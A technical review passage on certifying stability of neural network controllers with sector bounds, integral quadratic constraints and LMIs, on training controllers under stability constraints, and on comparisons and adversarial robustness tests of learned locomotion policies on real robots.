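A sector bound also uses the direction of the controller's response. Write tanh(v) = s v, where the ratio s depends on v. For tanh, s always lies between 0 and 1, so its graph lies between two straight lines through the origin with those slopes. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.8s) x(t)

and the factor in brackets lies between 0.4 and 1.2. This rules out doubling but still doesn't prove stability, because s approaches 0 for large v. The controller can never push harder than 1, however far away x is.

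A local sector bound excludes large inputs. If |v| is at most v̄, then s is at least tanh(v̄)/v̄. The state x moves closer to zero at each step whenever s is above 0.25, which is true for |v| below 3.997, or |x| below 4.997. If x starts in this range, it stays there, so the bound continues to hold and x converges to zero.

| What the proof uses | Largest factor per step | Proven to converge |
|---|---|---|
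| Lipschitz constant 0.8 | 2 | nowhere |
| Sector from 0 to 1, for all x | 1.2 | nowhere |
| Sector from 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 | for \|x\| up to 2.39 |
| Sector from just above 0.25 to 1 | just below 1 | for \|x\| below 4.997 |

The value in the last row is also the true limit. At x = 4.997 the push cancels the growth, so the state stays there. From 5.1 it moves outward to 5.12. No other controller could do much better, because pushes of at most 1 can't bring x back from beyond 5.

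The sector bound is a small-gain argument around a different center. With s between 0.25 and 1, the controller's push lies between 0.2x and 0.8x, so it is 0.5x plus a remainder of at most 0.3|x|. Counting the 0.5x as part of the plant reduces the plant's factor from 1.2 to 0.7. Adding the remainder gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, the same limit as before.

### Integral quadratic constraints

With several state variables, checking every constant value of s is not enough, because s changes as the state moves. For example, the mass on a spring in the section on gain scheduling was stable at every fixed stiffness but unstable when the stiffness switched. The question of which linear systems stay stable with a nonlinear function in the loop dates back to Lur'e and Postnikov in 1944, according to LTH's lecture slides *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017). Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that checking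 every constant slope in the sector would be enough, but this is false. The slides credit Popov with a solution in 1960.

Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, brought such conditions into one framework. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality on the input p and output q of a block that is hard to analyze. In discrete time, a block with a gain of at most 0.1 satisfies

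Σ (0.01 p(t)² − q(t)²) ≥ 0

where the sum runs from the start to any later time. A neuron with input v and output w, in a sector from α to β, satisfies

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

at every step. The engineer removes the block from the loop and keeps only its inequality. Whatever holds for all signals that satisfy the inequality also holds for the real loop. As KTH's *Integral quadratic constraints* explains, the analysis then becomes a convex optimization. Researchers have found IQCs for delays, saturated motors and unmodelled dynamics, so one proof can cover a network together with all of these.

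An IQC can also include past values of p and q, which a filter stores. The 1997 theorem used frequency-domain conditions and allowed constraints that hold only over infinite time. In *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Seiler, Packard and Balas related the theorem to Lyapunov-type conditions. Proofs for neural networks mostly use "hard" IQCs, which hold over every finite time horizon, because a local sector is valid only if the state has stayed in the right region so far.

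The one-neuron loop shows how an IQC and a Lyapunov function combine. Take the sector from 0.5 to 1, which is valid for |x| up to 2.39, and try V = x². With v = 0.8x, the program looks for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

(1.2x − w)² − x² + λ(w − 0.4x)(0.8x − w) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, treating w as a free variable. With λ = 2, the left side simplifies to −0.2x² − w², so the condition holds. The λ term is never negative for the real tanh, so the first two terms, which are the change in V, must be negative. The left side is a quadratic expression in x and w, so the condition is an LMI for a 2 × 2 matrix. For this loop, a suitable λ exists for every interval short of the true limit.

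### The certified pendulum and car

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended this calculation to networks with several layers. They collect the inputs of all the activation functions in one vector v and the outputs in another vector w. The weights make the control input u and the vector v linear functions of x and w, and the only nonlinear relation left is wᵢ = tanh(vᵢ) for each neuron i. If all biases are zero, the condition is

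V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

where V = xᵀPx. The program looks for the matrix P and one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. With two state variables and 64 neurons, this is an LMI for a matrix with 66 rows and columns.

The local sectors depend on how large each neuron's input can get. Yin and colleagues choose an interval for the first layer's inputs and compute the smallest and largest values that can reach each later neuron. A second group of LMIs ensures that the first layer's inputs stay in this interval throughout the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. V decreases at every step, so a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the plant returns to rest. A wider interval allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so the engineer tries several widths and keeps the best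 result.

Yin and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, half a metre long, with a mass of 0.15 kg and a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, had two layers of 32 tanh neurons each. The pendulum itself is nonlinear because gravity acts in proportion to the sine of the angle θ. They treated the difference θ − sin θ as another uncertain block, which lies between 0 and 0.087θ for angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. They also used a sector bound to account for the motor's limit.

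The certified ellipse lies within those 42 degrees. The motor is strong enough to lift the pendulum from rest at almost 72 degrees, so the certificate covers only part of the range the hardware could handle, though the trained network may not be able to lift the pendulum from that angle.

The second plant was a car at 28 metres per second, about 100 km/h, with four state variables for its position and direction relative to the lane. The network again had two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle could not exceed 30 degrees. The engineers also allowed for a 10% multiplicative uncertainty in the steering actuator, meaning any stable linear dynamics with a gain of up to 0.1. Training had included random road curvature, but the proof covers only a straight road.

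For the car, Yin and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons, one using only sectors and one that added an "off-by-one" IQC. This IQC uses the slope of tanh to relate each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next. With sectors alone, the program could find a certificate only if the first layer's inputs stayed within ±0.67. Adding the IQC raised this limit to ±1.4. It also enlarged the certified region at a fixed interval of ±0.6, where the determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9. The IQC also makes the LMI larger, because its filter adds 64 state variables, one per neuron, to a plant with four.

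Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far the output of a loop with a neural network controller can drift from that of a loop with a trusted conventional controller. Engineers often already have such a controller at the European Space Agency, where two of the team work. The analysis starts both loops from the same state and uses IQCs to bound the difference between their outputs, relative to the size of the outputs themselves. The result applies to plants that follow a moving target as well as to those that return to rest. The team tested the method on a robot arm with one joint and on a model of the Apollo lander.

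### Constraints for ReLU networks

Sector and slope bounds from 0 to 1 fit ReLU as well as tanh, but they ignore much of what is special about ReLU. Its output w is never negative and never less than its input v, and it always equals either 0 or v, so w(w − v) = 0. A network with two neurons shows how much these facts can add. Let

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.8 (w₁ − w₂), with w₁ = relu(x) and w₂ = relu(−x)

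Since w₁ − w₂ is x, this loop is x(t+1) = 0.4x(t), which is stable from every starting point. Slope bounds from 0 to 1 can't prove it, because an activation function that always returns zero satisfies them too, and the plant would then grow by 20% a step. The ReLU facts are enough. For any numbers w₁, w₂ and x,

−(w₁ − w₂ − x)² = (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) + w₁w₂ − w₁(w₁ − x) − w₂(w₂ + x)

For ReLU, the first two products on the right are never negative and the last two are zero. The square must therefore be zero, so w₁ − w₂ equals x.

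*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) extended constraints on products of neuron outputs to neurons at different time steps. For example, one neuron's current output and another's output from two steps earlier are both nonnegative, so their product is too. The constraints include the past N steps, where N is called the horizon. They build on the constraints for a single ReLU in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues tested the new constraints on a small recurrent network with two ReLUs and computed an upper bound on its gain from disturbances to output.

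| | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain bound, ReLU constraints | 4.02 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| Gain bound, slope constraints | 14.2 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Run time, ReLU constraints (seconds) | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Run time, slope constraints (seconds) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The true gain of this network is at least 1, because a single positive pulse in the first disturbance reaches the output unchanged and both neurons then stay at zero. The bound of 1.14 is therefore at most 14% too high, while the bound from the slope constraints stops improving at 1.70. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a longer horizon never makes the best bound worse. They call their network an academic example, and it is hard to predict the run time for hundreds of neurons from run times of about a second for two.

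### Deep networks and incremental gain

The number of rows in the full LMI grows with the number of neurons. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues ran it on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using synthetic networks with 50 neurons per layer. It worked for networks with 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, but ran out of memory at 80 layers.

Their incremental analysis compares two runs of the same loop. The incremental gain limits how much the outputs can differ when the disturbances differ by a signal of size 1. This suits networks with biases, because a bias can shift or remove the plant's resting point, and a Lyapunov function centered on a known resting point is then useless.

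To save memory, Wang and colleagues split the LMI into one for the plant and one for the network, connected by three matrices. Small gain is the special case in which two of these matrices are multiples of the identity and the third is zero. Their method uses a fast Lipschitz algorithm to summarize all layers but the last, then adjusts the three matrices in turn for up to ten rounds. The remaining LMI includes only the last two layers and the plant, so its size doesn't depend on the network's depth. The table gives each approach's lowest bound on the incremental gain for a plant with five state variables.

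| Method | 60 layers | 80 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LMI | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced LMI | 7.75 | 7.73 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 9.20 | 9.35 | 10.29 |

At 60 layers, the reduced LMI's bound is about 1% worse than the full LMI's, and small gain's is 20% worse. Wang and colleagues found that the reduced LMI took about as long to run as small gain on networks with up to 120 layers of 20 neurons, but they timed only one check, not the search for the lowest bound. At 5,000 layers, only the algorithms that use explicit formulas finished. An algorithm that solves a small optimization problem for each layer ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm ran out of memory.

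Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another to dock. The network had two layers of 256 tanh neurons and an output layer of two, and each thruster's gain could be wrong by 5%. The full LMI bounded the incremental gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's motion at 1.15, the reduced LMI at 1.23, and small gain at 1.79. This network is closer to real controllers than one with thousands of layers. The full LMI could still be solved for it, so the reduced LMI is more useful for wider or deeper networks.

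All the plants in these tests are stable with the network disconnected. In the docking example, an LQR controller stabilizes the spacecraft and the network only adds a correction. The method requires this because its constraints allow every activation function with slopes from 0 to 1, including one that always returns zero. It can't certify a network that stabilizes the plant on its own, like those of Yin and colleagues, unless the engineer first moves a stabilizing linear part into the plant.

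Incremental convergence also doesn't guarantee the plant comes to rest. In the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + (−1)ᵗ, the difference between any two runs halves at every step, but each run ends up alternating between −2/3 and 2/3. Wang and colleagues construct a time-varying loop that meets their conditions and never settles. If one run converges to a resting point, all the others converge to it.

### Model bounds and missing certificates

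These methods don't require trust in the training process, but they still require a model of the plant. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume that the matrices of the nominal plant are known, as do Zenati and colleagues. Ma and colleagues study controllers that receive a new measurement only when the state has changed by more than a threshold, and relate that threshold to the size of the certified region. They consider it unlikely that a network will stabilize a plant from every starting point, and aim for local guarantees.

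A stability certificate computed for the wrong plant can include states from which the real system diverges. The one-neuron controller provably brings x back from 4.5 if the plant's growth factor is 1.2, but if the factor is 1.3, x moves from 4.5 to 4.85 and keeps growing. An engineer who knows only that the factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3 can repeat the calculation for the whole range, which gives a certified region of |x| < 3.30. This requires stating the range, as robust control does. A policy trained with domain randomization comes with a list of ranges for a simulator, but the engineer must still turn that simulator, with its contacts and friction, into a linear plant with a few bounded blocks, and the bounds may be too wide for any certificate to exist.

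If the program finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable, because the sectors may be too loose or the plant may need a Lyapunov function that isn't quadratic. The alternating search of Wang and colleagues can also fail when the full LMI has a solution, so their program reports "unknown" instead of "unstable". With μ, a lower bound above 1 comes with a specific plant that fails. The LMIs for neural networks produce no such counterexample, so to show that a loop is unstable, the engineer has to find a diverging run by other means, such as simulation. An engineer can also enforce a certificate during training instead of searching for one afterward.

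## Training neural controllers under a stability constraint, 2021 to 2026

A network trained only for reward may have no certificate to find, because nothing in its training steered it toward one. Several groups have therefore made stability part of the training problem:

maximize over K: the expected reward, subject to the loop being stable for every plant in the uncertainty set

The reward can come from a simulator as detailed as the programmer likes, but the stability constraint needs a linear model with a few bounded blocks. The two models don't have to match, and what a stability certificate proves depends on how they differ.

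### Projection after each learning step

One approach lets the learning algorithm change the weights freely, then moves them to the nearest values that have a certificate. Fangda Gu and colleagues (2022) used it for recurrent networks. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extended it to a larger family of networks and to guarantees against disturbances. The controller in that paper is a linear system with its own state variables, connected to a set of neurons that may feed one another in a loop, with ordinary layered networks as a special case.

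The search for a certificate is an LMI only while the weights are fixed. During training the condition contains products of the unknown weights with the Lyapunov matrix P and with the multipliers of the sector bounds, so it is no longer convex. The pair of stable loops from the first section shows the difficulty. For the plant x(t+1) = u(t) with u = Kx, they correspond to the gains

K₁ = [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and K₂ = [[0, 0], [4, 0]]

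but the gain halfway between them is unstable.

The remedy is the substitution K = YX⁻¹ from the scenario approach, which makes X and Y the unknowns. Here X₁ = diag(20, 1) certifies K₁, and X₂ = diag(1, 20) certifies K₂. With these choices Y₁ equals K₁ and Y₂ equals K₂. Halfway between the two pairs, X is 10.5 times the identity and Y is [[0, 2], [2, 0]], so the gain is

K = YX⁻¹ = [[0, 0.19], [0.19, 0]]

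which removes 81% of the deviation at every step. In the new variables, any point between two certified controllers is again a certified controller.

For a network with memory the change of variables is longer. Junnarkar and colleagues adapted one that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali had published for H-infinity control in 1997. It makes the condition convex in the controller, P and the neurons' multipliers together. The multiplier for the plant's own uncertainty still appears in a product with the controller, so the program has to hold it fixed during the projection. The training loop is:

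1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights from θ to θ′.
2. The program holds θ′ fixed and looks for a certificate. If it finds one, it keeps θ′ and saves the certificate, and goes back to step 1.
3. Otherwise it translates θ′ into the new variables, using the last saved certificate, and finds the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. This point supplies a new P and new multipliers for the neurons.
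4. It holds these fixed, which leaves an LMI in the original weights, and finds the weights nearest to θ′ that satisfy it. Then it goes back to step 1.

Step 3 already produces a certified controller, but its weights may be far from θ′. When Junnarkar and colleagues trained directly in the new variables, the results varied more between runs and the reward sometimes dropped suddenly. Even in step 4, the nearest weights may not give the most similar reward, so a projection can undo part of what the network has just learned.

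The loop was first tested on a simulated pendulum whose reward penalized only motor torque. Networks trained without the constraint learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall. The certified network had to hold it up, and did so with about a tenth of the penalty incurred by a linear controller with the same guarantee, though it took longer to bring the pendulum upright. The proof relies on a sector bound for the sine of the angle that holds only within half a turn of upright, and it does not establish which starting states keep the pendulum in that range.

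Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, object that such constraints could slow learning and limit what the network can express. They do not test this, but the pendulum results give it some support. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, because training became unstable in the larger network. The arithmetic in each projection grows with the sixth power of the number of state variables plus neurons, so doubling both makes a projection take 64 times as long. Projecting only at every twentieth step saves time, but it raised the cost from 0.02 to 0.23.

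Junnarkar and colleagues also tried penalizing violations of the condition, which requires no LMI solver during training. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as projection. On their other test plant, a penalty strong enough to produce a certificate kept the network close to its starting point, and its reward was about a quarter of the projected network's.

### Controllers that are stable for every setting of the weights

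The alternative is to write the controller in a form that cannot destabilize the plant, whatever its weights are. Ordinary gradient descent can then train it without any projection. The form is the Youla parameterization, which dates from the 1970s, and it uses the same cancellation as the separation principle in LQG control: if the model is exact, the input does not affect the Kalman filter's prediction error y − Cx̂. Take a controller that already stabilizes the plant and add a term:

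u = −Kx̂ + Q(y − Cx̂)

where Q is any stable system. Since u has no influence on the prediction error, no signal can travel around a loop through Q. Q only adds a bounded input to a loop that is already stable. For linear plants the converse is also true, so every stabilizing linear controller has this form for some stable Q.

Q can be a neural network with memory, provided that the network is stable by itself. Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester developed, are stable by construction. For example, a memory that holds one number, q(t+1) = λq(t) + v(t), is stable if |λ| is below 1, and setting λ = tanh(p) guarantees that for every real p. A recurrent equilibrium network does the same with matrices, using formulas that turn freely chosen parameters into weights that satisfy a stability LMI. Wang and Manchester combined these networks with the Youla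 parameterization in 2022.

The guarantee depends on the model inside the controller. Take the balancing robot with a = 1.5, exact measurements and the gain −1.1. The prediction error

d(t) = x(t) − 1.5x(t−1) − u(t−1)

is then simply the last disturbance, and u = −1.1x + 6d gives a stable loop. If a is really 1.6, d also contains 0.1x(t−1). Without disturbances the robot follows

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.6x(t−1)

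and the tilt grows by 6% a step, although the gain −1.1 alone would have been stable for any a up to 2.1. Limiting the gain of Q restores the guarantee. By the small-gain theorem, any Q with a gain below 5 is safe at a = 1.6, and a recurrent equilibrium network can have such a limit built in.

Unlike projection, this approach avoids solving LMIs during training, but it requires more assumptions. According to Junnarkar and colleagues, some versions apply only to linear plants, and an extension to nonlinear plants assumes that a stabilizing controller is already available. Their method does not need such a controller and applies to plants with uncertain blocks.

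### The flexible rod on a cart

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar et al., 2024; American Control Conference, 2025) uses projection to enforce a disk margin. The plant is a 1 kg cart carrying an upright metal rod, 1 metre long, with a 0.1 kg mass at its tip. The rod bends but has no joint at its base. The controller measures only the tip's position and pushes the cart with at most 20 newtons.

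Training used a flexible model with four state variables: the cart's position, the tip's deviation from it, and the two velocities. The certificate used a rigid model with two state variables, in which the cart and rod are a single mass. The required disk margin of 0.353 guarantees a gain margin of 3 dB (any gain factor from 0.70 to 1.43) and a phase margin of 20 degrees. The certified network had two state variables of its own and 16 tanh neurons.

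An episode lasted 2 seconds, or 2,000 steps. Each step earned a reward of exp(−|x|²) + exp(−u²), so the highest possible total was 4,000. Two kinds of unconstrained network reached about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same certified margins about 1,500, averaged over three runs each. Junnarkar and colleagues interpret this as a typical trade-off between performance and robustness.

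The comparison between the certified network and the linear controller is fair, since both met the same requirement through the same kind of training. The figure of 3,000 is harder to interpret. A controller that never pushes collects exp(0) = 1 at every step, for a total of 2,000 points before any reward for the state, and this already beats the linear controller. In their dissipativity paper, which used the same flexible plant, reward and episode length, Junnarkar and colleagues report that the unconstrained networks did not stabilize the plant. If that was also true here, the 750-point gap between 3,000 and 2,250 does not measure performance lost to robustness, because the networks with the higher score failed to stabilize the plant.

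### What a certificate on the rigid model covers

The certificate proves stability for the rigid model. It would also cover the flexible rod if the ratio of the flexible response to the rigid response stayed inside the certified disk at every frequency. For slow motions the ratio is close to 1. If the one mass missing from the published parameter list is also 0.1 kg, the ratio tends to about −0.13 far above the rod's bending frequency, which means a fast push to the right moves the tip slightly to the left. This value is far outside the disk, so the certificate does not cover the flexible plant on which the network trained.

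The loop with the flexible rod may still be stable, because a controller with low gain at high frequencies can tolerate a change of sign there. A disk of the same size at all frequencies does not account for this, so the evidence for the flexible rod is the reward in 2-second simulations, as it would be for any other trained policy.

In the dissipativity paper, Junnarkar and colleagues chose the uncertainty set to include the flexible rod. The set contains all plants

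G(s) + Δ(s)/s, with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1

where G is the rigid model. A certificate for the whole set also holds for the flexible plant, even though the LMI contains only the rigid model's two state variables. With the masses used above, the difference between the models peaks at about 0.11 at the rod's resonance, so the bound would have to be slightly larger to include it. The certified network again earned clearly more than a linear controller with the same guarantee, and came close to an unconstrained network of the same type. Neither certificate accounts for the 20-newton limit on the force.

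### Adversarial training for certified performance

Sector bounds on known functions, such as a sine or a motor limit, make the certified region smaller than it needs to be. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) keep the known functions exact and use a quadratic bound only for what is unknown. They train the controller together with a second network, the storage function, which generalizes the Lyapunov function to loops with disturbances.

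The adversary here searches for states and disturbances at which the certificate's conditions fail, rather than pushing the robot, and training penalizes the violations it finds. When the search has found none for a while, the region is enlarged and training continues. Because the search can miss violations, the program α,β-CROWN checks the conditions after training by computing a guaranteed lower bound for a function over a box of inputs. If the bound is too low to show whether the conditions hold, the program splits the box and tries again on the pieces.

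The plant was a simulated pendulum with a motor barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. One test allowed a disturbance torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit, and the other allowed the delivered torque to differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity (in rad × rad/s), with the computing time in brackets.

| Method | Disturbance torque | Uncertain motor |
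|---|---|---|
| LMI with sector bounds | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 (36 minutes) | 7.1 (106 minutes) |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 (32 minutes) | 8.1 (115 minutes) |

The final region in the first test is 78 times as large as the LMI's, but it was already 51 times as large before any training. Most of the gain therefore comes from a less conservative proof. Retraining the controller made the region only 16% larger than a better storage function did alone.

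The certified performance is also modest. In the first test, the state is guaranteed to be at most 100 times as large as the disturbance. At the largest allowed torque, 0.075 newton metres, this bound would permit an average deviation of 7.5 radians, more than a full turn. The useful guarantee for the angle is that the pendulum never leaves the certified region.

### Implicit networks and a performance gap over linear control

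Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study networks without memory whose neurons may feed one another in a loop. Such a network may not define a unique output. For example, η = relu(2η − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1. The solution is guaranteed to be unique if, for each neuron, the absolute values of the weights from all neurons, including itself, sum to less than 1. They enforce this condition at every training step, but check stability and cost with linear matrix inequalities only after training. If the check fails, they train again. They call the procedure a heuristic because it isn't guaranteed to find a certifiable controller.

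The example used to demonstrate the certificate is the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), controlled by a hand-built network of two neurons. The linear matrix inequality (LMI) gives an upper bound on the cost of 1.30 times the square of the initial state, compared with a true value of 1.07 times. Removing the loop between the neurons raises the true cost by only 0.4%, so the example shows that the proof works for networks with such loops but gives little reason to prefer them.

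Their other result is a proof that a network can beat every linear controller, including those with memory, on the plant

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), with |u| ≤ 1

The initial state is uniform between −1 and 1, and the cost is the sum of x² over time. A linear controller's first push is a fixed multiple of x(0) plus a constant. It has to stay within the limit for every initial state, so the multiple can be at most 1 in size. The best such push, −x(0), leaves half of the deviation, so a linear controller's average cost is at least 1/3 + 1/12, or 0.417. The network pushes with −1.5x(0) where the limit allows it and with full force elsewhere. It removes small deviations in one step and all others in two, and its average cost is 0.361.

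The proof is correct, but the result depends on the rules of the comparison. The linear controllers must never exceed the limit, whereas the network that outperforms them is a linear gain of −1.5 followed by clipping. Connecting that gain to a motor with this limit would produce the same controller without a neural network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui attribute the advantage to using a high gain near the target and saturating further out, and they note that no such result is possible against arbitrary nonlinear controllers.

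In a larger example with two state variables, a clipped LQR controller has a cost of 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best unclipped gain found. The 1.36 figure is an average over 200,000 simulated starts, not a certified bound. The paper leaves margins against disturbances and model errors to future work.

### Plant sizes

| Certified example | State variables of the plant in the proof | State variables of the controller | Neurons |
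|---|---|---|---|
| Rod on a cart, disk margin | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Pendulum, projection | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Pendulum, adversarial training | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Implicit network | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All of these tests were calculations or simulations. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 36 state variables, 18 for the positions of its body and joints and 18 for their velocities. If its policy had two layers of 256 neurons, the sixth-power rule implies that each projection would take roughly 800 million times as much arithmetic as for the rod on a cart. Splitting boxes scales badly with the number of state variables, because halving the range of each of the 36 once produces 69 billion boxes.

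## Learned policies and model-based controllers on real robots since 2019

Walking robots have far more state variables than the plants in these certified examples, so engineers rely on trials instead. They run a learned policy and a conventional controller on the same robot, or look for pushes and sensor errors that make it fall.

### Head-to-head tests

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes an early comparison, made in a forest, between a learned policy and a leading model-based controller on the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy learned in simulation and walked outdoors without further training. It was faster than the model-based controller on moss, in mud and in vegetation, and used less energy for the distance. The model-based controller reached 0.199 metres per second on moss and 0.197 in mud. An operator set the robot upright whenever that controller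 failed, which the learned policy never did. The figures exclude these failures, so they overstate the model-based controller's performance.

*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) on BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid. Each controller had to keep the robot stepping in place on synthetic grass, foam and smooth concrete. The learned policy worked on all three. The MPC kept the robot stepping on grass for 15 minutes but was unreliable on foam and concrete, even after more tuning. Tanaka and colleagues give no trial counts. The learned policy was slower, with a top speed of 0.18 metres per second against the 0.25 reported for the MPC in an earlier paper.

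*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports that a learned policy ran Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the default controller's top speed. A manufacturer may have reasons to limit a commercial robot's speed, so we can't infer from this ratio how fast a model-based controller could run.

Trial counts are often small. The ANYmal team ran ten trials per condition to test both controllers on crossing a step with and without a 10 kg load. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) also used ten trials per method and terrain to test how a Unitree G1 humanoid gets up after a fall. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of 26%.

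The choice of baseline controller matters as much. The G1's default recovery controller, for example, plays back a fixed sequence of joint positions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier comparisons on quadrotors and found that learned policies often had unfair advantages. Researchers optimized the policy for the quantity they later measured, trained it on the kind of flight they later tested, or gave it more information about the path ahead than the model-based controller received.

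Kunapuli and colleagues then optimized a learned policy and a conventional controller for the same reward on a quadrotor carrying an arm. The conventional controller had two nested loops, one for position and one for attitude, and an automatic search tuned its eight gains. Most of the learned policy's lead disappeared. The policy recovered faster from an initial error, while the conventional controller settled closer to the target.

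Model-based control has also clearly outperformed learned policies in some tests. *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) compares the two on a simulated obstacle course with ANYmal. An MPC that plans its footholds ahead crossed a set of stepping stones, while a learned policy that had never trained on stepping stones fell between them.

### Where the gain comes from

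None of these tests isolates randomization, because the learned policies differ from the model-based controllers in many other ways. The most important difference is probably how they handle contact with the ground. A foot can be in the air, planted or sliding, so four feet give 81 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. A model-based controller usually has to fix in advance which feet will be on the ground. BRUCE's MPC can adjust the timing of its steps but not their order, and it has to keep stepping to be ready for a push. The learned policy stands still until someone pushes it, then takes as many steps as it needs. It was trained on uneven ground with random kicks, masses wrong by up to 20%, and commands delayed by up to 40 milliseconds.

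A neural network can also use far more measurements than a linear model can conveniently handle. One ANYmal policy takes 208 terrain heights as input, along with the robot's joint angles and velocities. The MPC used to cross the stepping stones needed a separate program to find suitable footholds in the terrain map, and that search took 39 milliseconds on average and up to 77.

BRUCE's policy computes commands for all 16 motors in 3.2 milliseconds, 50 times a second. The MPC solves an optimization problem 500 times a second and needs extra calculations to convert the result into motor positions. Learned policies also handle motor limits without special difficulty. The quadrotor policy, for example, was trained with its commands clipped to what the propellers can deliver, so it learned to fly within those limits.

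Learning a policy replaces some engineering work with other work. Tanaka and colleagues didn't have to tune feedback gains, but they wrote a reward with eleven terms and trained the policy in four stages of increasing difficulty. They also modelled the play in BRUCE's leg linkages, and policies trained without this play tended to fail when the robot tipped backward.

### Searching for a fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversarial network to find weaknesses in a control policy that its makers' own tests might miss. They first tried it in simulation on a simple walking policy for ANYmal, allowing pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, roughly a fifth of the robot's weight. Four standard tests, including random steady pushes and sudden impacts, produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversarial network made the robot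 fall every time.

These results are consistent because random draws almost never produce the well-timed sequence of pushes that the adversary learned. A thousand random trials without a fall show, with 95% confidence, that random pushes of that kind topple the robot less than 0.3% of the time. People rarely find such a sequence either. When Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each with a joystick, only three made the robot fall.

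When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the walking policy's reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done in 2017, it failed to topple the robot. A walking reward is mostly for following the commanded speed, so an adversary can lower it without causing a fall. They therefore gave the adversary its own reward, which penalized it for every moment the robot stayed up and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the motors. They also penalized large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output smoother and more like real sensor errors.

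Their main target was a policy that had rarely failed in the underground tunnels of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition run by the US defence research agency. This time the adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and shift the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees. Real estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. On flat ground, this attack made the simulated robot fall and the real one lose its balance. When Shi and colleagues limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, both stayed up. In simulation, no single kind of attack succeeded within the chosen limits, but combining any two of false orientation, bad commands and small forces on the feet did.

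A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same limit could still topple it. Training against the adversary worked better. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the adversary in 5% of cases and random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries then failed to topple it even with orientation errors of 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. The retrained policy's speed tracking in normal walking changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

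However, retraining protects a policy only against the kinds of attack the adversary tried. Shi and colleagues retrained the simpler policy against pushes whose sideways component was always in the same direction, and the next adversary knocked the robot over by pushing from the other side. If a learned adversary finds no successful attack, that doesn't prove the policy is safe.

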